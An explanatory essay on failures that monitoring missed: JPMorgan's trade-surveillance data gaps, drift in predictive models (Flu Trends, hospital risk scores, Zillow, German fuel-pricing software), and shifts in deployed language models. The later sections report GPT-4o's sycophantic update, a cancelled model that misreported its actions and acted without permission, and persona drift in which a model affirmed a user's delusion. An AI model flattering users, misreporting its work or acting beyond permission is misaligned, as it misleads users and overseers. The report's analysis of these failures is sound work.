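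In March 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million. The OCC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* criticized the bank's data controls and oversight of its trading venues. The Federal Reserve (2024) fined the bank another $98.2 million. In May, the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but credited $100 million for the payments to the other two regulators, bringing the total to about $448 million. JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's findings on the size and causes of the gaps and said it had closed them by 2023.

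JPMorgan also said in February 2024 that its review of the missed data was nearly complete and had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. Banking Dive quotes the statement and reports that the OCC ended its order for corrective action in March 2026. The review is somewhat reassuring, but JPMorgan conducted it while regulators were investigating the bank.

Missing data raised no alarm because surveillance systems issue alerts only when the orders they receive match a suspicious pattern. An exchange whose orders never reach the monitor therefore produces no alerts, just like an exchange where everyone trades honestly.

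Watching for a sudden drop in volume might not have helped either. The gaps went back at least to 2014, about when JPMorgan started using the system, so there may never have been a drop. For the exchange with the largest gap, even a fixed baseline could have set normal volume at less than 1 percent of the true figure.

### Testing whether a monitor receives its data

A gap that exists from the start becomes visible only when someone compares the monitor's data with an independent source.

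| Check | Would it have found the largest gap? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did any data arrive today? | Probably not, because some messages got through | Partial losses |
| Has volume fallen since last month? | Probably not, if the gap was there from the start | Old faults |
| Is every venue where the firm trades on the monitoring list? | Not if the exchange was on the list | Partial losses |
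| Does the number of messages match the exchange's count? | Yes | Wrong or empty fields |
| Does an artificial case of spoofing raise an alert? | Yes, if it used an affected connection | Faults on other connections |

Reconciling counts is simple. If an exchange counts *S* messages from a firm's customers and the surveillance system loads *R* of them, the missing share is

1 − *R*/*S*

If the exchange counts 10 million messages and the system loads 80,000, 99.2 percent are missing. A daily check would reveal this on the first day. Even JPMorgan's quarterly check could have revealed its gap within about three months, instead of seven years, if it had included the direct feeds.

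The exchange's count has to reach the firm separately from the feed being tested, or the same fault could reduce both numbers. Staff also need separate counts of new orders, changes, cancellations and trades, because a firm can have a complete record of its trades and still lack nearly all the orders that would reveal spoofing. They should also count each customer's messages separately. If the check tolerates a 1 percent loss overall, all the messages from a customer who sends 0.5 percent of the total can go missing without causing an alarm.

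Message counts can match even when the contents are unusable. If every cancellation arrives without its time, for example, the two-second rule never triggers an alert. Staff can test for this by adding an artificial spoofing sequence of marked messages to the feed where it enters the firm, then checking that an alert appears within a set time. They can't place fake orders on a real exchange, and adding the messages directly to the alert program would miss any fault in the feed.

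Suppose 1 percent of messages disappear at random and a test sequence needs all of its 20 messages to raise an alert. One test fails with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

and at least one of ten tests fails with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Missing messages are harder to catch when the losses are not random. JPMorgan's came largely from three customers, so a thousand tests through another customer's connection could all have succeeded without revealing the problem. Every connection therefore needs its own test. If analysts don't know which alerts are artificial, the tests also measure how often people overlook an alert or wrongly dismiss it.

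The CFTC ordered an outside consultant to assess JPMorgan's venue lists, automatic data reconciliation, alert settings and routine testing. The CFTC's director of enforcement, Ian McGinley, also told other firms to test whether their systems were receiving complete exchange data (CFTC, 2024).

### Punishment after the harm

Surveillance that takes days or years can stop a spoofer from continuing, but much of its value depends on deterrence. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement* (Johnson, 2024), a CFTC commissioner distinguishes specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the party that pays it, from general deterrence, its effect on others. She presents both as aims of the JPMorgan settlement but does not measure either.

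A trader who expects to make $1 million by spoofing and would face a $10 million penalty has a financial reason to stop if he thinks the chance of paying it is above 10 percent. If the penalty would come eight years later and he discounts future costs by 8 percent a year, that chance has to be above about 18.5 percent. Slow enforcement therefore weakens deterrence as well as letting the harm continue. JPMorgan's surveillance gap reduced the bank's chance of catching a spoofer, but it didn't weaken deterrence for traders who didn't know about it.

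The 2020 settlement did not lead JPMorgan to find the gap. Johnson wrote that the improvements the bank had promised then had failed. The case provides little evidence about whether penalties deter spoofing, because JPMorgan said it did not know about the missing data. But the bank paid a very large fine for poor supervision and still overlooked a fault it would have found by comparing two numbers.

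Later punishment also leaves much of the harm in place. A regulator can make an offender repay people who lost money, but years afterwards it is hard to work out who would have traded at what price without the fake orders, and compensation comes too late for a firm that has already failed. Deterrence works only on people who are choosing whether to break a rule, so it has little effect on mistakes like those at Knight and Citigroup, or on pricing algorithms that raise margins without instructions to do so. It suits spoofing better, because a spoofer acts deliberately, usually needs many repetitions to make much money, and does only a little harm each time.

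## 2014 to 2023: predictive systems that decayed over months

A predictive model can become inaccurate without any change to its code. Its developers use past cases to estimate how inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, relate to an outcome, such as death within 30 days. The model applies that relationship to new cases, so it stays accurate only as long as the relationship holds.

If x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome, the probability of any combination of the two is

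P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes which cases come in, and P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome in a given case. Machine-learning researchers call a change in P(x) covariate shift and a change in P(y | x) concept drift.

Suppose a hospital's model gives older patients a 20 percent risk of some complication and younger patients 5 percent. If half the patients are older, the model predicts an overall rate of 12.5 percent. If the share of older patients rises to 70 percent, the predicted rate rises to 15.5 percent. The model is still right about both groups, and staff can see the change at once in the admission records. But if the share stays at half and a new treatment halves the risk for older patients, the true rate falls to 7.5 percent while the model still predicts 12.5 percent, and the admission records look the same as before.

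Comparing predictions with outcomes is the only way to detect the second change, and outcomes often arrive late. If the complication can appear up to 30 days after admission, the hospital waits 30 days for its first complete data, and then for enough cases to tell a change from chance. Some outcomes never arrive. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

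### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from internet searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure from laboratory and medical reports, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by chance, such as searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. The engineers removed those searches. The model then missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, and the engineers revised it that year.

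From August 2011 to September 2013, the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the 2011–12 season they were more than 50 percent too high, and at one point in the next season they were more than double the CDC's figure. The journal *Nature* reported the error in February 2013.

Google's changes to its search engine are a likelier cause of the model's two years of errors than news reports about a bad flu season. Those reports may have led healthy people to search for symptoms, but a brief panic can't explain errors that lasted so long. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting related search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes probably increased searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold, and the volume of those searches closely tracked the model's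 errors. The same number of searches would then have corresponded to fewer cases of flu, which is concept drift. The evidence is indirect, because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model.

The CDC's figures came within weeks, so late outcomes were not the main problem. Western Electric's rule, which raises an alarm after eight readings in a row on the same side of the expected value, would have raised one by mid-January 2013 even if the eight weeks without an overestimate had been spaced to delay it as long as possible. It would probably have done so about a year earlier. Eight in a row would have been a reason to investigate, though weaker evidence than in a factory because each week's error tended to resemble the previous week's.

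A simple forecast from old CDC data had about a third less error than Flu Trends, and a combination of the two had less than half of Flu Trends' error. The searches therefore still contained useful information, which regular correction against the CDC's figures would have preserved. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Hospital models that still rank patients correctly

A risk model can fail in discrimination or in calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to patients who fall ill than to those who don't. Calibration is the accuracy of the predicted risks, and it is poor if, for example, only 10 percent of the patients given a 20 percent risk fall ill. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave discrimination unchanged, but a hospital that treats everyone above 15 percent would treat many more people.

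In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used admissions from 2003 to U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models of a patient's risk of sudden kidney damage in hospital. They tested each model on the next nine years of admissions. All seven kept their discrimination but overpredicted the risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in two machine-learning models, a random forest and a neural network. Overprediction was strongly linked to changes in how often kidney injury occurred.

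*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months each at one large healthcare organization. Doctors were using these systems, whereas the kidney models ran on past records. Nobody changed the four systems' models or thresholds during that time. The three figures in the table are for the tests before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than one without it. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

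| System | Wait for outcomes | Ranking score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

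A hospital that watched only the ranking score would have seen almost nothing wrong with systems A and B in the first six months. The decline had little connection with changes in patient demographics and a much stronger one with missing inputs, which in A and B were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. A hospital can count missing inputs when each prediction is made, without waiting for outcomes. The evidence comes from only four systems from one organization, so it is uncertain how well this early warning would work elsewhere. The missing data also may not have caused the decline.

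Drift also doesn't always matter. In another set of hospital models, those for delirium and sepsis lost some calibration over the years but remained just as useful for deciding whom to treat.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. Its offers depended on forecasts of resale prices months later, so it discovered most of its errors only after a delay.

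In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It was therefore buying homes about three times as fast as it was learning from sales whether it had paid too much. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

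Zillow had stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, but it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. The losses were therefore slow to stop as well as slow to detect.

People disagree about how much of this the algorithm caused, and Zillow gave different explanations. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) recounts that in October the company cited a backlog of renovations and limits on its capacity. In November its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also pointed to the amount of money the business needed.

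The explanations are partly compatible, because a backlog delays sales and each forecast then has to cover a longer period. But a backlog alone doesn't make a company pay too much for a house. Barton's explanation favors Zillow's managers by blaming the market, but they had chosen to buy more than 3,000 homes a month before they knew how the previous months' purchases would turn out.

A company can lose money buying homes based on forecasts that are right on average. Suppose three homes will each resell for $400,000, and a program values them at $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. If the company offers these amounts and the owners know what their homes are worth, only the second and third owners accept, and the company overpays by $10,000 on average. A test of the program on all three homes would show no bias. The best supported conclusion is that uncertain forecasts became expensive for Zillow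 because it bought so many homes based on them.

### German gas stations

Pricing software at German gas stations seems to have slowly become better at making money. The software became widely available in 2017. Stations change their prices often and must report each change to a federal database, so researchers had detailed price records, but nobody had recorded which stations used the software.

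Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden, lasting changes in how they set prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures of its pricing behavior changed within four weeks. About 30 percent of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was already changing, which would confuse cause and effect. The researchers therefore relied on decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

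Adoption raised margins, the difference between wholesale and retail prices, by an average of 9 percent at stations with competitors, but had no such effect at stations without any. Where two stations competed with each other, margins rose by nearly 30 percent if both had adopted. The rise took time, and the researchers suggested that the programs had needed about a year to learn how to keep prices high, according to econlife (2020), an economics blog.

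To see how this might happen, suppose two stations each earn 8 cents a liter. One cuts its price by a cent and gains customers, but the other's program matches the cut within minutes. Both now earn 7 cents a liter on about the same sales as before. A program that adjusts prices according to past profits will gradually stop making such cuts and will keep an increase that the other station follows, even if the owners never speak to each other.

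Stations without competitors showed no effect, which supports this explanation, because software that only predicted demand better should have helped them too. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, still say only that the software may have softened competition. The delay might also have come from owners changing the settings as they gained experience.

A regulator who compared margins before and six months after adoption would probably have found no increase and might have ended the inquiry. Checking the software's performance would not have revealed the problem either, because its buyers wanted higher margins. The researchers presented their findings by 2020, about three years after the software spread, although the price data had been available throughout.

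### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When someone acts on a model's warning, the outcome no longer shows whether the warning was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment keeps the patient's blood pressure from falling, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

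Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such patients a month. Its model correctly estimates a 40 percent risk for 100 of them and a 2 percent risk for the other 900. Doctors treat the 100, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases those patients would have had.

| | Nobody treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of flagged patients | 40% | 40% |
| Observed rate among them | 40% | 10% |
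| All cases in the month | 58 | 28 |
| Share of cases that the model flagged | 69% | 36% |
| Ranking score | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The model is as good as before, and it prevents 30 cases a month. But an analyst who has only the second column will conclude that it overstates risk fourfold and misses most cases. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, the new version will give the same 100 patients a 10 percent risk. If the hospital treats only patients whose risk is above 20 percent, it will stop treating these patients, and the 30 cases will return.

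*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) reports a simulation of this effect with a published model and real patient records. The researchers assumed that clinicians treated some of the patients the model had flagged, and changed some of their outcomes from bad to good. The more often clinicians intervened and the better the treatment worked, the further the measured accuracy fell, although the model never changed.

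The opposite error is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. If a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, the doctors may withhold treatment, and the deaths then confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can harm patients this way while its discrimination stays good, and that worse discrimination after deployment can be a sign that the model is helping.

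Successful treatment could account for part of the fall in calibration that Kopanitsa measured, because staff used systems A and B to decide which patients needed urgent attention. Kopanitsa found only a weak link between calibration and how often staff acknowledged or overrode the alerts, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The kidney models don't have this problem, because they ran on old records and could not influence anyone's treatment.

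### What the remedies miss

Hospitals and companies have four main ways to keep a model from going out of date.

| Remedy | What it can find or correct | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled re-evaluation against recent outcomes | Lasting loss of accuracy | Fast drift between reviews, and the effects of treatment |
| Fixed reference set of old cases | Faulty updates to the software | Any change in the world |
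| Held-out cases, where staff don't see the prediction | Whether the warnings are still right | Small changes, because few cases are available |
| Retraining on recent data | Known drift | Faults in the recent data itself |

Scheduled updates are easy to organize, but models can drift between them. Davis and colleagues recommended updating models when their performance changes rapidly, rather than only once or twice a year. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues more broadly that every prediction model has an expiration date, which is usually unstated.

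A model that nobody has altered gives the same answers to a reference set of old cases each time, so it passes the test even if all its new predictions are wrong. The set is useful when a supplier updates the model. It can also reveal missing inputs if staff send the cases through the same data connections as real ones.

Holding out cases is the most direct way to deal with the effect of treatment on outcomes, but also the hardest to justify. If the hospital in the example hides the predictions for a random 5 percent of patients, that group will include five flagged patients a month. The hospital needs roughly 100 of them, or 20 months of data, to tell a true risk of 40 percent from one that has fallen to 30 percent. If the risk is still 40 percent and nobody treats these patients, 30 of them will suffer harm that treatment would have prevented. Statisticians can instead compare similar patients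 who did and did not receive treatment, but if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, there are few untreated patients to compare.

The mildest form of retraining is recalibration, which adjusts patients' predicted risks without changing their ranking. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies tested. Recalibration would have suited systems A and B in their first months, but it could not have restored the ranking that system D lost. A hospital can also rebuild the whole model from new data. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) warns that this risks fitting the model to chance patterns, because the new data is often much scarcer than the old.

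Some models trigger their own updates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) describes models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients in New York would survive for 28 days. After every 500 patients, a program checked the models' calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated them if the error exceeded a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals. Confirming that a patient had survived still took 28 days, a long time in the first wave of a pandemic. Automatic updating also changes the baseline, so someone needs to keep the original model and compare the updated one with it.

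### How well hospitals monitor their models

American hospitals use predictive models widely, but many do not check them consistently. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed a 2024 national survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Among hospitals with predictive models, 53.3 percent monitored most or all of them after deployment. Another figure covers three checks: testing for accuracy on the hospital's own patients, testing for bias on those patients, and monitoring after deployment. For most of their models, 32.6 percent of these hospitals did none of them.

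Healthcare Dive reported more reassuring federal figures for the same year, with 79 percent of hospitals evaluating or monitoring their models after deployment. The figures probably differ because Everson and colleagues counted only hospitals that monitored most or all of their models, while the federal figure seems to include those that monitored fewer. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could truthfully say it monitors its models even if it compares predictions with outcomes only once a year, without accounting for the effects of treatment.

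Research published in 2026 suggests that monitoring is often basic. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring in radiology frequently consists of informal comments from users, audits of old cases and reports of harm to patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how monitoring works in live use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists monitoring after a product reaches the market as one of four critical gaps in American regulation.

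Meanwhile, hospitals have adopted generative AI, which is harder to check in this way. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 percent of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Its most common use was writing notes from recordings of medical appointments. A sepsis prediction can eventually be compared with the patient's outcome, even if treatment has altered that outcome, but there is no single later event to compare a note with.

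## 2023 to 2026: language models whose behavior shifts unnoticed

The hospital models lost accuracy even though nobody had changed them. The companies that run commercial language models, by contrast, keep retraining them, rewording their instructions and moving them to new computers. The product name stays the same, and users often don't learn about the changes.

By July 2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. OpenAI denied degrading it. The company kept dated copies of its models, so outsiders could test the complaint. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 copies of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

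| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes a program that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52% | 10% |
| The same, after removing text that isn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Gives an opinion when a survey question asks for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows on programs show opposite changes. The June version put marks around its code that format it for a chat window but stop it from running. With the marks removed, its programs were correct more often than those from March.

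In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar objection to the test on prime numbers. The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the right answer in the study was always "prime", this switch looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. They concluded that the study showed a change in the model's behavior but not a loss of capability, meaning what the model can do with a suitable prompt.

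Chen and his co-authors then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The fall from 84 to 51 percent on this balanced test doesn't fully answer the objection, because the new numbers were easy. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84 percent, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut. The test can't show whether GPT-4 used the shortcut or really checked the numbers.

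The length of the answers is clearer evidence of a change in behavior. The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. The June version had stopped following that instruction.

A drop in a score can therefore come from the format of the answers, a habitual guess or a real loss of ability, and a tester has to measure these separately. The tester also needs to know how much answers vary between runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, and 2.8 percent of the March answers and 7 percent of the June answers differed between runs. Between the two versions, 27 percent differed, far more than chance would explain. Many answers can also change when the average score changes little. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2 percent of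 its answers changed.

Comparing two dated copies of a model can't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that put the same questions to ChatGPT every day or every month, which gives a fixed baseline and a date for each shift. This method detects only changes that affect the answers to those questions.

The distinction between behavior and capability matters little to someone whose software depends on the model. A program that expects bare code stops working when the model adds extra marks, even if the code is good.

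### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

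The flattery came from training, in which a program scores the model's answers using several reward signals and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

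The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the good test results and released the update.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on users' approval, the same kind of evidence used in training. If people like flattery, rewarding the model for their approval produces more flattery, and a test based on their approval then rates that flattery well. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users were pleased. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being told today that a decision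 is right and regret it a month later, after the trial has ended.

OpenAI promised to treat faults in behavior as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It seems to have done so in September 2026, when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. The cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would now block the release of a model that users like because of testers' unease alone.

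### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days and changed the model in one recognizable way. Later that year, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a harder problem when three faults in the systems that run its models overlapped. The table is based on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Claude models of increasing size.

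| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Wrong settings on one type of chip | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 2 September |
| Fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

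Users began to complain in early August, when the first fault affected only 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual variation. On 29 August a routine change in how it distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. The share of affected requests peaked at 16 percent two days later. Anthropic had opened an investigation by late August and made its first fix on 2 September. On 12 September it reported in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found all the causes.

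The reports contradicted one another because the faults affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many, while other users noticed nothing. The remaining faults produced different symptoms in different models.

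Anthropic tested its models and tried changes on small groups first, but the tests did not detect the problems users were describing. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault could spoil part of an answer without changing the test score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the compiler fault. They removed it the following August, thinking they had fixed the cause, and exposed the deeper fault.

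Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check this, though the details of the faults make its explanation credible. Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

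### Two cases from 2026

Users complained again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model itself was unaffected, so a test that sent it questions directly would have found nothing wrong.

The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored high as the default.

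The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use did not reveal the bug, which appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week, and the fix came on 10 April.

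On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

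Users who suspected a deliberate change in March were partly right, since Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed, though the company says it never intentionally degrades its models. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had canceled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

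OpenAI's case that spring, in which its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, was sillier but lasted longer. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked staff to include the word when they looked into the complaints. They found that its use had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

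A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. A second investigation found that most of the mentions came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Training for this personality had rewarded answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, and training on some of the models' own answers reinforced it.

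OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, discouraging these mentions. A company can undo a faulty update in a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a habit that has entered the training data may last until the next model. A slight tendency to overstate certainty could spread in the same way, but nobody could find and count instances of it by searching for a word, as they can with goblins.

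### Why complaints come early and are hard to read

Users noticed most of these faults before the companies' tests detected them. Users try far more tasks than any test set contains, work in the actual product, and return to sessions after a break. But complaint rates are a poor measure of faults that affect few answers.

Suppose that people complain about 2 percent of sound answers and 10 percent of faulty ones, and that the company accepts one false alarm per million answers. Lorden's formula then gives these delays for a fault like Anthropic's first:

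| Answers counted | Rise in complaint rate | Answers needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, 0.8% of them faulty | 2% to 2.06% | 1.3 million |
| All answers, 16% of them faulty | 2% to 3.28% | 3,900 |
| Only the misdirected requests | 2% to 10% | 160 |

A service with millions of users can collect 1.3 million answers quickly, but its normal complaint rate doesn't stay fixed at 2 percent. A price rise, a new feature or a critical news story can easily move it by more than 0.06 points, so more data doesn't help. Grouping the complaints does help, as it did when OpenAI sorted goblins by personality. But the company has to choose the right grouping, and watching hundreds of groups will cause more false alarms.

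Complaints also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. The programmer Simon Willison suspected in July 2023 that people were seeing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off (Willison, 2023). Other users miss a model they were used to. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans called the model's replacement inferior when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026. Such a complaint may come from a real fault, a difference in taste or attachment to the old model, and the person complaining may not know which.

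Users are also more likely to report a forgetful assistant than a flattering one. The most useful reports are specific. Anthropic said it was able to find the Claude Code faults because people posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. Published records of changes would help users write such reports by letting them check whether a problem began on the day of an update. Willison complained in 2023 that OpenAI provided no such records, and OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its notes on the GPT-4o update had contained too little information.

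### Drift within one conversation

A model's behavior can also change during a conversation while its software stays the same. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. A test with only one question and one answer cannot detect this fault.

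Researchers had already seen models lose an assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2, an open model from Meta, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. The experimenters attributed the drift to the model's declining attention to its system prompt as the conversation went on.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift inside the model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the average activations of three open models while each played 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant, and again while it answered as its usual self. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the usual self to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. If *h* is the model's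 activations and *v* is this direction, the inner product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how closely the model keeps to its normal character.

They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. One user, who had come to believe they were uncovering a new kind of mind, mentioned that relatives were worried. The model replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. A person in that state is unlikely to press the thumbs-down button, so complaints are a weak safeguard here.

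The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, so length alone did not cause the drift. Practical questions tended to bring a model back, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature pushed it away. A conversation can therefore escalate, with each answer encouraging the user's next message.

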